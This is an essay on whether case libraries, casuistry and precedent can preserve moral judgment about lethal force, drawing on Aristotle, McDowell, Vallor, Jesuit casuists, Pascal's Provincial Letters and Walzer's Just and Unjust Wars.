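# Casuistry, precedent and case-based reasoning as ways to preserve moral judgment about lethal force

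## What would it mean to store moral judgment in cases?

Casuistry is moral reasoning that settles a new case by comparing it with cases already judged. Priests once used it to set the penance for a sin, and hospital ethicists now use it to advise on questions such as when to take a patient off a ventilator. Common-law courts do something related when they follow earlier decisions, and since the early 1980s computer scientists have built programs that solve a new problem by looking up an old one. All these methods use a case library, which is any organised collection of judged cases, on paper or in a computer.

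Decisions about killing are a hard test for libraries of cases. A soldier or police officer who has made many such decisions well knows something that a newcomer does not. A collection of those decisions might preserve that knowledge for later use, or it might help only people who already have much of it. Which is more likely depends on the kind of knowledge.

### Practical wisdom

The usual starting point is what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. The *Nicomachean Ethics* defines it as a true and reasoned capacity to act where human good and harm are at stake. It differs from scientific knowledge, which proves things that could not be otherwise, and from craft, which aims at a product separate from the activity. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as generalities. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome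 is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light. Aristotle thinks young people can be mathematicians but not practically wise, because mathematics works by abstraction, while familiarity with particulars takes years of experience. He likens practical wisdom to perception, the kind by which we see that a figure is a triangle.

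Many philosophers doubt that anyone could write such an ability out as rules. McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the classic modern argument, using kindness as the example. A kind person attends to other people's feelings, but sparing one person's feelings is sometimes wrong because someone else's rights are at stake, and a truly kind person can tell when. The rule "spare people's feelings" therefore needs an exception, and the exception will need qualifying too. McDowell argues that however subtly someone drafted a code of such rules, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck even the drafter as wrong. This could happen without the drafter changing his mind, because no general formula had captured what he thought in the first place.

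McDowell supports this with Wittgenstein's example of a man told to keep adding 2. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted both the instruction and whatever he was in fact doing. A finite run of correct steps does not by itself fix the next one. McDowell uses the example against a certain picture of rules, but it is also awkward for a case library, which is a finite run of verdicts.

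Critics reply that the argument depends on a very demanding idea of virtue, on which a virtue only ever produces right conduct. If a virtue such as kindness merely supplies reasons for and against an act, perhaps people could list those reasons. But somebody would still have to decide which reasons outweigh the others in each case.

### Cases, paradigms and precedents

Cases seem to offer a way around the difficulty because they keep some of the particulars that a rule leaves out. A judged case is a record of facts, a verdict on them and, usually, the reasons for the verdict. If a teacher accepts an essay a week late because the pupil was in hospital, and writes down the decision and the reason, that note is a judged case. Hardly anyone would dispute the verdict, so it can also serve as a paradigm case, one so clear that people compare other cases with it. Suppose a second pupil is late after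 sitting up for two nights with a sick brother. The teacher is doing casuistry when she asks how similar this is to the hospital case and how much the differences matter.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, whose 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry* revived the method, define it in similar terms. Their definition, quoted in Tallmon's *Casuistry* (2001), adds that the reasoning leads to expert opinion about particular obligations, framed in maxims that hold with certainty only in typical conditions. *Principles and Particularity* (Arras, 1994) gives an example from research ethics, where the paradigm of wrongdoing is the Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners, some of whom they killed by freezing. Arras compares this with a nursing home's plan to film patients with Alzheimer's disease to learn why they refuse food. These patients cannot give informed consent either, but almost everything else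 differs, including the danger, the setting and the presence of a review board, so the casuist may conclude that the study is permissible.

A precedent is an earlier decision that later decision-makers must follow or explain away. The teacher's private note is not a precedent, since she may change her mind next term, but it becomes one if the school tells its staff to treat her ruling as settled. A colleague who thinks the ruling too lenient must then follow it unless he can distinguish it. Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters. He might point out, for example, that this pupil had a laptop on the ward and spent the week playing games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes two kinds of authority a past decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances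 in which the court made it give good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is, and common-law courts must often follow such a decision even when they believe it was a mistake. Anyone planning a library of decisions about killing would have to choose between these kinds of authority, because the same records could serve as respected advice or as binding rulings.

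Case-based reasoning, the version from artificial intelligence, retrieves similar past cases and adapts their solutions. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a doctor who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment to work out what to do for the current one. In their four-step account, the program retrieves the most similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution after testing it, and retains whatever seems likely to help in future. Systems usually also draw on general knowledge, such as a model of anatomy, some heavily and others barely at all.

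### Why the question arises for lethal force

Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that automation could cause soldiers to lose their moral skill, which she calls moral deskilling. People learn to use force ethically as they learn other difficult things, through repeated practice and correction from those who already do it well. A supervisor who has a fraction of a second to veto a machine's choice of target, or dozens of drones to watch, gets little such practice. Yet only someone who has learned by making such decisions is fit to overrule them. Decision trees and legalistic templates could have the same effect as robots. Vallor grants that whether a given technology deskills its users is an empirical question, and she bases her argument on theories of virtue and expertise, not measurements of soldiers.

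Later writers have disagreed. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls moral deskilling a tangible threat, arguing that soldiers normally acquire military virtues through repetition on the job. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical damage by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individuals' character. *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) is more optimistic about the martial virtues and cites the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. Their performance is evidence against the idea that distance from danger ruins a soldier's judgment. It is less relevant to Vallor's supervisor, because a pilot who chooses his own targets still gets practice in moral judgment.

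Aristotle says that practical wisdom is not the kind of thing a person can forget. If he is right, veterans will keep theirs, and the danger is that recruits will never acquire it. The loss would then become apparent late, perhaps after the officers who could have taught the recruits had retired. Recording what veterans decided, and why, in a case library while there are still veterans to ask therefore seems a sensible precaution.

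### The storage view and the practice view

On the storage view, a good case library preserves practical wisdom by itself. One argument for this view is that Aristotle's young man lacks acquaintance with particulars, and a judged case is a particular with the judgment attached, so a recruit who studies several hundred cases in a sense acquires other people's experience. Cases may also be the most secure part of moral knowledge. Arras reports that casuists find moral certainty in responses to paradigm cases. People are surer that the Nazi experiments were wrong than they are of any theory about why, and most would reject a theory on which they were acceptable. A library could preserve such verdicts even if people never agreed on the underlying principles. Aamodt and Plaza also cite psychological studies in which both experts and beginners solved problems largely by recalling past cases. If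 much of expertise consists of remembered cases, recording the cases should preserve much of the expertise.

The practice view holds that a case library guides only people who keep exercising judgment with it. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything in the last paragraph and still ask how the recruit would know which of those several hundred cases to think of. Tallmon writes that ascribing relevance is itself an act of *phronesis*, since it takes practical wisdom to understand how similar cases relate to one another and to tell the important particulars from the marginal ones. If so, readers need much of the judgment the library was supposed to provide before they can use it.

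Arras makes a similar objection to "hard core" casuists, who have little use for principles of any kind. He argues that they need norms of moral relevance, implicit or explicit, to put a case in one line of precedents and not another. But if those norms can be explicit, a defender of the storage view can reply that the library could hold them alongside the cases. McDowell's argument would then apply to the norms, which would sometimes go wrong, like any other code. Philosophical argument can't settle how often they would go wrong, or how badly.

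Few authors hold either view in a pure form. Jonsen (1991), a leading advocate of cases, says in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* that casuistic reasoning is above all prudential reasoning. "Prudence" is the traditional English word for *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, so he does not think cases are enough on their own. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* criticizes casuistry for this dependence. Practical wisdom requires attention to the goods at stake as well as to the details, and people who disagree about the goods may study the same cases and still disagree.

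Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, come close to the practice view when they argue that exercising *phronesis* does not involve following rules or generalisations. But they are arguing against the idea of a virtuous machine, and their argument may not rule out a library for human readers. Vallor denies that reading ethics textbooks or legal briefs produces moral skill without practice, and doubts that simulators have the necessary gravity. Yet she would welcome systems that pointed out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or gave them feedback on how they tend to make decisions. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, likewise allows that technology could raise moral skill as well as erode it.

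### Four tasks for a library

"Using a case library" covers several activities, and a library might support some well and others hardly at all. Suppose a car approaches a military checkpoint at night and fails to slow down, and the soldiers on duty have trained on records of earlier checkpoint shootings.

Someone has to find a relevant case. This step looks the easiest to hand to a computer, which can search thousands of records for cars, checkpoints and darkness faster than any officer can remember them. But a search for cars would miss a case about a fishing boat that ignored a naval patrol, which might be the most instructive precedent.

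Someone then has to judge which features of the case matter. Lawyers and computer scientists call a feature that counts for or against a verdict a factor, and deciding that a feature or a whole case bears on the new one is a relevance judgment. Whether the driver could read the language on the stop sign may matter, for example, but the record of an earlier shooting will omit this if the officer who wrote it never thought to ask. Aamodt and Plaza describe a doctor who finds it useful to recall an earlier patient, and they assume in a parenthesis that the two patients shared important symptoms and not, say, hair colour. A doctor can safely make that assumption because of medical training. Even a complete record of the facts does not settle how widely a ruling applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manufacturer held liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking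 ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. That ruling might apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure if its maker is careless.

The next step is to weigh the factors. The car is moving fast, there may be children in the back, and a bomber attacked this same checkpoint last week. An earlier verdict shows how one set of factors was weighed, but the new set is seldom identical. McDowell would add that "weighing" can be a misleading word. In his account of courage, given what the situation requires, the brave person no longer counts the danger to himself as a reason to run away at all, so he does not weigh it against his duty. A library that assigned each factor a fixed weight could not record that a factor had stopped counting.

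Finally, somebody has to revise the collection by adding new cases and correcting or withdrawing old ones. Doctors can learn from whether the patient recovers, but shootings give much poorer feedback. An inquiry may establish months later that the car's brakes had failed, which makes the death more terrible but doesn't show that the soldier, who could not have known, judged badly. A soldier who rightly holds fire may still die in an explosion. People therefore have to decide which verdicts were good, because they can't tell from the outcomes. On Vallor's account, the people fit to do this are those who have had to make such decisions themselves.

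## How did casuists reason about killing, and where did they go wrong?

Jonsen and Toulmin came to casuistry through their work with a national commission that Congress created in 1974 to say when scientists may experiment on human beings. According to Goffi (2001), in *La nouvelle casuistique et la naturalisation des normes*, its members began comparing cases without planning to, although each brought a different set of values. Gaffney (1990), reviewing *The Abuse of Casuistry*, writes that the eleven commissioners largely agreed about particular cases but disagreed once they discussed principles. This struck Jonsen and Toulmin, who took it as a sign that people do better when they start from cases. Gaffney complains that they give no reason to think the agreed verdicts were correct.

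Casuists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often agreed about killing too, which makes it a good subject for pressing that complaint. Many of them thought a gentleman was permitted to kill a man for slapping him in the face.

### The method, applied to one killing

The old casuists never explained their method. Jonsen later reconstructed it in three steps: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. Tallmon sets these out in detail. Suppose a baker wakes at night and a stranger comes at him on the stairs with a knife. The stairs are narrow and the baker can't get past. He swings a poker and the stranger dies. It later turns out that the stranger had stumbled and dropped the knife an instant before the blow landed.

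Morphology means working out the structure of the case. Jonsen pictures a case as a ring of circumstances around a centre of maxims, short sayings that distil experience. In a hard case the maxims conflict. The baker's are "Thou shalt not kill" and the old legal saying that one may repel force by force. Goffi points out that even the commandment needs interpreting before anyone knows whether it covers animals, an unjust attacker, or a murderer who sincerely repents after a fair trial. To find the circumstances that matter, Jonsen goes through a fixed list of topics. For medicine, these are the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life and the wider context. Each leads to narrower questions, such as whether a patient who refuses treatment understands what that means. A priest hearing the baker's confession would want different topics, perhaps the danger, the ways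 out, the force used and the baker's purpose. He would ask whether the baker could have shut himself in the bedroom, and whether he recognised the stranger as someone he hated. If neither answer counts against the baker, the case depends on the dropped knife.

Taxonomy places the case in a series that starts from a paradigm. Jonsen's medical example starts with a brain-dead patient, whom nobody has to treat because the patient is already dead. It moves on to patients in a persistent vegetative state and then to patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and disagree more as the series moves away from it. For the baker, the paradigm is an attacker about to kill an innocent person who cannot escape. The series then moves to an attacker who has just dropped his knife, then to one who has dropped it and is backing away, and then to one who is already in the street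 with the cashbox under his arm.

A paradigm at the other end helps too. Keenan (1996), in *The Return of Casuistry*, considers a religious order that must decide whether to reject a candidate solely because he has HIV. He places the case between two clearer ones, the thorough medical examination that candidates ordinarily take and a poor school district that tests would-be teachers to screen out those who may drain its resources. The baker's case likewise lies between self-defence and revenge. A paradigm of revenge might be a man who hunts down his attacker a week later. The baker's case is much closer to self-defence, because he had no time to see that the knife had gone.

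Kinetics is the effect of one judged case on the verdict in another. Jonsen compares it to a moving billiard ball striking a stationary one. Certainty about the paradigm carries over to the baker's case, slightly weakened, and the priest absolves the baker. The baker's case has now been judged too, so the next priest, who has to decide about the attacker backing away, may compare that attacker with the man who dropped his knife and forget the original paradigm. Jonsen accepts that unusual circumstances can sometimes turn a marginal case into a paradigm, so later cases can be compared with it instead of the original.

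Such growth was often useful. For centuries, Keenan says, people had understood a papal ruling of 1237 as forbidding marine insurance, and by the early sixteenth century merchants financing long voyages could not live with that. They petitioned theologians at the University of Paris, including John Mair, who asked whether an insurer guaranteeing the value of a cargo was any different from a captain who undertakes to deliver it. The theologians found the two alike and so had grounds for allowing insurance. Confessors also found that the older handbooks did not fit the people in front of them. Jerome Nadal, an early Jesuit, recommended that they study cases for an hour a day. (The manuals that Catholic moralists wrote from the eighteenth century on worked the other way, from principles down to cases.)

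### From life to property

The chapter on homicide in *De Iustitia et Iure* (1605), by the Flemish Jesuit Leonard Lessius, shows how casuists arranged their material. Lessius asks whether one may kill any living thing, whether one may kill sinners, whether a private person may kill a criminal or a tyrant, and whether one may kill a daughter caught in adultery. His eighth question is whether one may kill someone to defend one's own life.

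Most people who know the casuists' arguments about killing know them from the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who quoted the casuists at length in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657 to discredit them. Pascal sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement bitterly opposed to the Jesuits, and the Jesuits accused him of misquoting. But he named his sources and often gave paragraph numbers, so readers could check the quotations.

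Self-defence had not always been so readily accepted as a paradigm of lawful killing. Pascal's *Letter XIV, to the Reverend Fathers, the Jesuits* (1656) cites canons that imposed seven years' penance for it, and a bishop who approved of banning a priest for life for killing a robber with a stone in self-defence. By the time Lessius wrote, casuists treated killing to save one's life as plainly lawful and could compare other cases with it.

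Some casuists permitted killing to protect property. Exodus and the Roman Twelve Tables both forbade killing a thief in the daytime if he did not defend himself with weapons. Lessius knew this and agreed that a court would punish an owner who did it. But he thought the owner blameless in conscience if he could not be sure of getting his goods back any other way, since nobody has to risk his property to save a robber's life. Juan Azor, whom Pascal quotes in *Letter VII* (1656), permitted killing even a thief who is running away.

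The casuists then had to say how much property justified a death. Reginald and Tanner required that it be something a judicious man would consider very valuable. Luis de Molina set the figure at six or seven ducats, but added that he would not venture to condemn someone who killed over a single gold crown or less. Antonio Escobar, who compiled the opinions of twenty-four Jesuit authors, turned this into a general rule that one may kill a man for a crown.

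The Jesuits protested that Molina's sum was much larger than Pascal had said, and that Pascal had left out his advice to keep to the moderation of a just defence. Pascal had the stronger case on the sum, because Reginald, himself a Jesuit, understood Molina to forbid killing over three, four or five ducats. It is less clear whether Molina permitted killing over a crown. He declined to condemn it, which is weaker than permitting it, although Pascal argues from other passages that he did mean to permit it. Either way, a confessor who relied on Escobar's compilation got the amount without Molina's hesitation. That is a discouraging example for the storage view, because the hesitation recorded an experienced man's unease.

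### From property to honour

Killing for honour was less absurd than it now sounds, because a soldier or courtier who refused a challenge could lose his livelihood. Layman allowed such a man to accept a duel for that reason. Jonsen and Toulmin devote a chapter of their book to the case of the insulted man, and Gaffney considers it one of the book's best historical sections.

Lessius held that a man struck in the face must not intend revenge, but may hit back at once, even with a sword, if he intends to avoid disgrace. The Jesuits did not invent this opinion. They attributed it to Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican, and Pascal replied that Lessius also claimed the support of Navarre and Henriquez. Some of the same theologians applied the idea to public affairs. Cruz Cruz (2009), in *La injuria al honor como motivación de guerra*, finds that Vitoria, Molina and Suárez counted an insult to a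 nation or its ruler among the injuries that could justify war.

Henriquez held that an insulted man may kill an assailant who is already running away. He reasoned that one may pursue a thief of one's honour just as one may pursue a thief of one's goods. He acknowledged that nobody can carry off honour in his hands like a purse, but argued that a man can still recover it by showing his greatness and so winning back people's esteem.

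Azor considered whether a man may kill to prevent a slap. He reported that some authors forbid it because a neighbour's life is worth more than our honour, but he sided with those who allowed it when there was no other way to avoid the insult. Baldelle allowed a man to kill someone who accused him of lying, if nothing else would silence the accuser. Lessius set out an argument for killing slanderers, even when their story was true, provided that they could not prove it. He condemned the practice, as Pascal later had to concede, but Hereau taught it in public lectures. Father Lamy allowed monks to kill slanderers in defence of their order's reputation, and Caramuel thought that a priest might sometimes have a duty to kill a slanderer. Caramuel also asked whether Jesuits were allowed to kill Jansenists, and decided that they were not, because Jansenists could not damage the Jesuits' reputation.

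Each of these cases looks fairly similar to the next, but the slanderer does not resemble the man on the baker's stairs. If a man may chase someone who stole his purse, it seems odd that he may not chase someone who took his honour. If he may use his sword against someone who slapped him, it is hard to see why he may not use it against someone whose words do the same damage. But the baker was about to die and had no other way to prevent it. The fleeing thief threatens nobody's life, the man who runs away after a slap has already done whatever harm he was going to do, and a slandered man can usually answer back.

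The casuists still recognised revenge as the paradigm of wrongful killing, but they kept killings from counting as revenge by a technique that the Jesuit in *Letter VII*, a character in a satirical dialogue, calls directing the intention. Under this technique, a man who kills over a slap commits a grave sin if he does it for vengeance, but not if he does it to preserve his honour. Purpose does matter morally, and the baker's priest was right to ask about hatred. But here both purposes lead to the same sword stroke at the same moment, and only the killer can say which he had. He can always satisfy the condition by thinking about his honour. Hurtado de Mendoza applied the technique to duels by allowing a gentleman to go to the appointed field meaning only to take a stroll, and to defend himself if his challenger attacked. Sanchez advised a man facing ruin through a malicious lawsuit to kill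 his enemy privately if he could, because he would then avoid both risking his own life in a duel and sharing in his enemy's sin of fighting one.

### "Probable in theory"

Some of these casuists had misgivings. Lessius wrote that killing for a slap was "probable in theory", but that one should not easily permit it in practice, because people might act from hatred or go too far, and there might be too many murders. Reginald said much the same about killing slanderers.

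"Probable" was a technical term for an opinion backed by good reasons or a reputable author. Under the doctrine of probabilism, a person could safely act on a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion was more probable. Because Lessius had called the opinion probable, only the reservation about practice kept the insulted man from safely acting on it.

Pascal's *Letter XIII, to the Reverend Fathers of the Society of Jesus* (1656) traces how that reservation disappeared. Escobar repeated it in his compilation, but added that Henriquez and others thought the killing safe in practice too, as long as one avoided the bad effects. In 1644 the Jesuits at Caen taught, without the reservation, that a man could answer a slap immediately with his sword to preserve his honour. Escobar later argued in his *Moral Theology* that the reservation had never made sense. He reasoned that what people may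 do in practice depends on what is lawful in theory, so they may act with a safe conscience on any opinion that is probable in theory. Pascal thought the doctrine could succeed only by developing slowly, because it would have horrified people who met it all at once.

Pascal is a little unfair to Lessius. He takes Lessius's "not easily" to mean "sometimes", and asks whether anyone would say that we should not easily permit adultery. This is a good debating point, but Lessius sounds more like someone who could not refute an argument and hoped people would not act on it than someone recommending a practice.

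### Pascal's attack and the papal condemnations

In *Letter XIV* Pascal reduces the casuists' case for killing in defence of honour to a syllogism: honour is worth more than life, one may kill to defend life, and therefore one may kill to defend honour. He rejects the first premise and says that loving honour more than life is a great evil.

His comparison with the courts gives a better reason than the syllogism does for separating honour from life. To condemn a man to death, he says, the law requires at least seven judges, none of whom the accused has injured. They must keep to the evidence of witnesses, and they even reserve the morning for such work so that their minds will be clear. The insulted man is judge, party and executioner at once, and he kills on the spot for an offence that no court would punish with death. A slandered man has time to go to court, which the baker does not.

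It is also a casuist's argument, because Pascal sets the disputed killing beside an accepted one and lists the differences. Elsewhere in the letter he cites church councils and Roman statutes much as a lawyer cites precedents, and he explicitly leaves aside killing to save one's own life. Gaffney finds Jonsen and Toulmin inconsistent about Pascal because they first allow that he may have been attacking only bad casuistry, sometimes from within the tradition, and then say that he rejected casuistry entirely. *Letter XIV* fits their first description better, at least on killing.

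In September 1665 Pope Alexander VII condemned a list of moral errors that included several of the opinions Pascal had ridiculed. Among them were the claims that a knight may accept a duel to avoid looking like a coward, that a monk may kill a slanderer who threatens his order, and that an innocent man may kill false witnesses and an unjust judge if he has no other way to escape. Alexander was not an ally of Pascal's, since he had confirmed the condemnation of the Jansenists on 16 October 1656, a week before the date of *Letter XIV*.

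On 4 March 1679, under Innocent XI, the Holy Office condemned sixty-five more propositions, whose text appears in the English collection *Sources of Catholic Dogma*. One permitted an honourable man to kill a slanderer when he could not otherwise avoid the disgrace, and to kill someone who slapped him and ran away. Another permitted killing a thief to save a single gold piece. The next two suggest that casuists had extended the defence of property further than Pascal reported. They allowed a person to kill in defence of goods he only hoped to own, and applied this to an heir unjustly kept from an inheritance and a man unjustly kept from a professorial chair or a church post.

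The two decrees also dealt with which opinions a person could rely on. In 1665 Alexander rejected the idea that a modern author's opinion counts as probable so long as the Holy See has not ruled it out. The 1679 list of condemned propositions includes the claim that a person always acts prudently when relying on some probability, however slight. The condemned propositions are listed without authors' names or context, so they cannot show whether Pascal quoted any particular Jesuit fairly. But they are good evidence that opponents of the Jansenists had also come across these opinions and thought them indefensible.

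### Was only the abuse at fault?

Jonsen and Toulmin reply that casuistry is sound and that the scandal came from its abuse. Their account of the method offers some support for this. If agreement weakens as a line of cases gets longer, a careful casuist should become less confident with each case and have very little confidence left by the time he reaches the slanderer. Henriquez and his successors compared each new case with the last one and treated the permission to kill as just as certain as before.

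But Jonsen's three steps include no rule for when to measure a case against the original paradigm again, and under kinetics a newly settled case can serve as the standard for the next. The insurance ruling came from the same kind of reasoning. Mair and his colleagues compared the doubtful case with an accepted one, found them alike and relaxed an old prohibition for merchants who badly wanted it relaxed. Pascal's fictional Jesuit similarly explains the leniency about honour by saying that without it nearly all gentlemen would have had to stay away from confession. If the insurance ruling was a proper use of casuistry and the leniency about honour an abuse, the reason must be that an insurer really is like a ship's captain and a reputation is not really like a purse. Casuists have to make such comparisons, but their method includes no test for which ones are good.

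The condemnations did little to change the form of the reasoning in later Catholic teaching. The article on self-defence in the early twentieth-century *Catholic Encyclopedia*, which New Advent republishes, still allows an owner to kill a thief who is carrying off his goods if he cannot recover them any other way. It infers that one may also kill in defence of chastity, because chastity is a much higher good than property. This is the same type of argument as "honour is worth more than life". Yet the article does not extend the argument to honour, and rules out killing to prevent or avenge an insult.

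The worry about too many murders is the best candidate for an internal check. It shows that Lessius and Reginald noticed something wrong with a conclusion even though they could not find the faulty step. Had they trusted the worry, they could have worked backwards and questioned the comparison between honour and property. Instead they treated the worry as a problem of public order, separate from whether the killing was right, so Escobar could dismiss it by asking them to be consistent.

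Disagreement among casuists did not stop the series either, because under probabilism dissent could not block a permission. Soto and Lessius denied that a man was permitted to kill the false witnesses and the magistrate who were conspiring to have him put to death, and Azor recorded the view that life is worth more than honour. But one reputable supporter might be enough to make an opinion probable, and every later author who cited it made it look stronger. Lessius eventually wrote that no casuist contested the right to kill to prevent a blow.

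This is probably the strongest point in Jonsen and Toulmin's favour, because probabilism is not an essential part of casuistry. The casuists could have compared the same cases under a rule of following the stricter opinion where life is at stake. The series would then have stopped early, perhaps at the fleeing thief. Such a rule would be a principle, though, and Jonsen and Toulmin wanted to rely less on principles. Gaffney defends principles on the ground that passion or partiality can dull even wise people's judgment, and principles keep it steadier.

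Most of the correction came from outside the Jesuit order. The theologians of Louvain censured Lamy's doctrine in 1649, and the king had Hereau confined to his Jesuit house for his lectures. Neither measure was enough. Pascal reports that in 1656 a Father Des Bois was teaching Lamy's opinion again, until the local parish priests started proceedings to make him retract it. Because the Louvain censors were themselves moral theologians, a defender of casuistry can say that the wider profession was correcting its own mistake. If so, the correction was slow, taking more than seventy years from Lessius's book to the decree of 1679, and it required a pope's authority to complete.

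The episode also poses a problem for the practice view, because these men heard confessions, taught other confessors and argued about cases for a living. Their practice may have been too narrow. In the confessional, a priest could question a gentleman who had defended his honour by killing a man who slapped him. He could ask for as long as he liked about the gentleman's motives and fear of disgrace, but he could not hear the dead man's account.

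## Can the history of war serve as a library of judged cases?

Historians of war have better material than the casuists' confessors had. A confessor usually heard one man's story, while letters, memoirs, orders and trial records can show a killing from several sides. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known attempt to build a morality of killing from such records. Walzer, an American political theorist, had campaigned against the Vietnam War and wanted to set out calmly the kind of moral argument that he and other protesters had been making. According to Parsons and Wilson's *Walzer and War* (2020), *Just and Unjust Wars* has been required reading for cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for most of the time since it came out.

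Walzer calls the proper method of practical morality casuistic. He starts with the rules that soldiers and citizens already appeal to when they argue about a war, finds episodes in which a rule gives a doubtful answer, and either amends the rule or explains why it should stand. He doesn't try to derive morality from its foundations, partly because he isn't sure what they are. He took most of his episodes from military history and memoirs, and he preferred memoirs by junior officers and foot soldiers, who he thinks make the toughest moral decisions in battle.

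### The man in the bath

The poet Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German soldier taking a bath seven hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. In Spain, George Orwell held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot Fascists, but this man was visibly a fellow creature. The Italian lieutenant Emilio Lussu was aiming at a young Austrian officer when the officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu found that he wanted one too. He believed it was his duty to fire, but killing a lone man like that seemed to him to be murder. He asked his corporal whether he would do it, and the corporal refused as well.

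Walzer concludes that all these men were entitled to shoot. Soldiers as a class train to fight, carry weapons and must fight on command. Each has therefore allowed himself to become a dangerous man, however few options he had, and he remains one while he washes. Lussu's refusal was a kindness, because the rules permitted him to shoot. Walzer assesses his witnesses' verdicts himself. He rejects Lussu's view that the killing would have been murder, but uses Lussu's hesitation as evidence of what a right to life is. We recognise that right in someone who isn't threatening us and is doing what we might be doing ourselves.

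History also helps to explain why the rule doesn't give soldiers more protection, which nobody could have worked out from Lussu's feelings about the cigarette. In the American Civil War, Francis Lieber's code of conduct for the Union Army forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them back to their lines. In principle, armies could extend that protection until they fought only in set battles. Walzer points out that such arrangements have never been stable, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, so the weaker side refuses to keep to them.

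Walzer then uses his verdict on soldiers to decide which civilians an army may attack. Workers in a tank factory partly resemble soldiers, because they make what soldiers need to fight. An army may attack them at work if it has no other way to stop production without significant risk, but not at home, since they are not armed men. Workers who pack army rations keep their full immunity, because soldiers need food like everyone else. Walzer concedes that this line may be too fine. A reader who cares more about the effect on the enemy than about what the workers are doing could draw it elsewhere, since an army can't fight for long without food either.

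### How much risk must a soldier accept?

Soldiers often foresee that an attack on a legitimate target will also kill civilians. The usual principle for such cases is double effect, which Walzer credits to medieval Catholic casuists. It permits the attack on four conditions. The attack must be a legitimate act of war, and its direct effect must be acceptable. The attacker must aim only at that effect and must not use the civilian deaths as a means to it. The good must be great enough to compensate for the harm.

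Walzer tests this against the memoir of Frank Richards, who served in the ranks in the First World War and had to clear village cellars by throwing bombs into them. He and another man shouted down one cellar twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer. Shouting was dangerous, because any Germans in the cellar might have come out firing. Under double effect, Richards could have thrown his bombs without warning, since he wanted only to kill Germans. But Walzer thinks shouting was no more than we expect of a soldier, so he amends the third condition. The attacker must also try to minimise harm to civilians and accept risk to himself in doing so.

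Walzer uses cases from the Second World War to work out how much risk soldiers must accept. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which made their bombing more precise but put them in more danger. In 1943 British and Norwegian officials wanted to destroy the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, to delay German work on an atomic bomb. They sent commandos instead of bombers because a raid was less likely to injure civilians. Thirty-four men died in a first, failed attempt. A smaller party then succeeded without casualties. Walzer concludes that an army must risk soldiers before it kills civilians, even when the target is very important and the civilians are relatively few. The duty ends roughly where any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Later, after the Germans had resumed production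 under much tighter security, American planes bombed the plant and killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians. Walzer seems to accept that raid.

Walzer applies the same standard to American infantry in Korea, who came under fire from a hillside and called in tanks and aircraft. More than an hour passed before they sent a platoon up through the scrub. Walzer says the platoon should have gone first.

But Walzer found no case from that war other than Vemork in which commandos took the place of an air attack. The French pilots and the Norwegian commandos were also sparing their own compatriots. Walzer believes that soldiers owe enemy civilians the same care, but he bases this on a theory of human rights and could not have learned it from either case.

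Courts sometimes judge the same episodes, but their decisions may leave the moral question open. In 1942 a German submarine sank the liner *Laconia*, which was carrying British servicemen with their families and 1,800 Italian prisoners of war. Admiral Dönitz ordered a large rescue. When Allied planes attacked the rescuers, he restricted the rescue to the Italians and then forbade his submarines to help the crews of any ships they sank. After an American admiral testified that his submarines generally left survivors in the water when helping them meant extra risk, the Nuremberg judges reaffirmed the duty to rescue but did not punish Dönitz for breaking it. Walzer thinks this was a proper judicial decision, but he makes the moral judgment himself. He argues that merchant seamen had by then become much like soldiers, so the Germans did not owe them rescue while the battle lasted. They did owe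 it to the women and children, and could not call it off in advance merely because another attack might come.

### Supreme emergency

All these verdicts assume that nobody may attack civilians deliberately. Walzer makes one exception.

In late 1940 the British told their bomber crews to aim at the centres of German cities. The crews could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that of the planes that reached their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. By early 1942 the crews had orders to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. The policy eventually killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

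Walzer defends the first part of this campaign as a response to a supreme emergency, a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful", and it looked close between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942. Britain had no other means of attacking Germany. He argues that leaders in that position must wager a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He insists that the bombing is still a crime, because the people in the cities have lost none of their rights.

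By July 1942, with the Soviet Union and the United States in the war, Churchill acknowledged that bombing was no longer the only way to win. Walzer therefore condemns the later raids, in which most of the bombing's victims died. He also condemns the destruction of Hiroshima, because Japan had never posed a threat like that of the Nazis.

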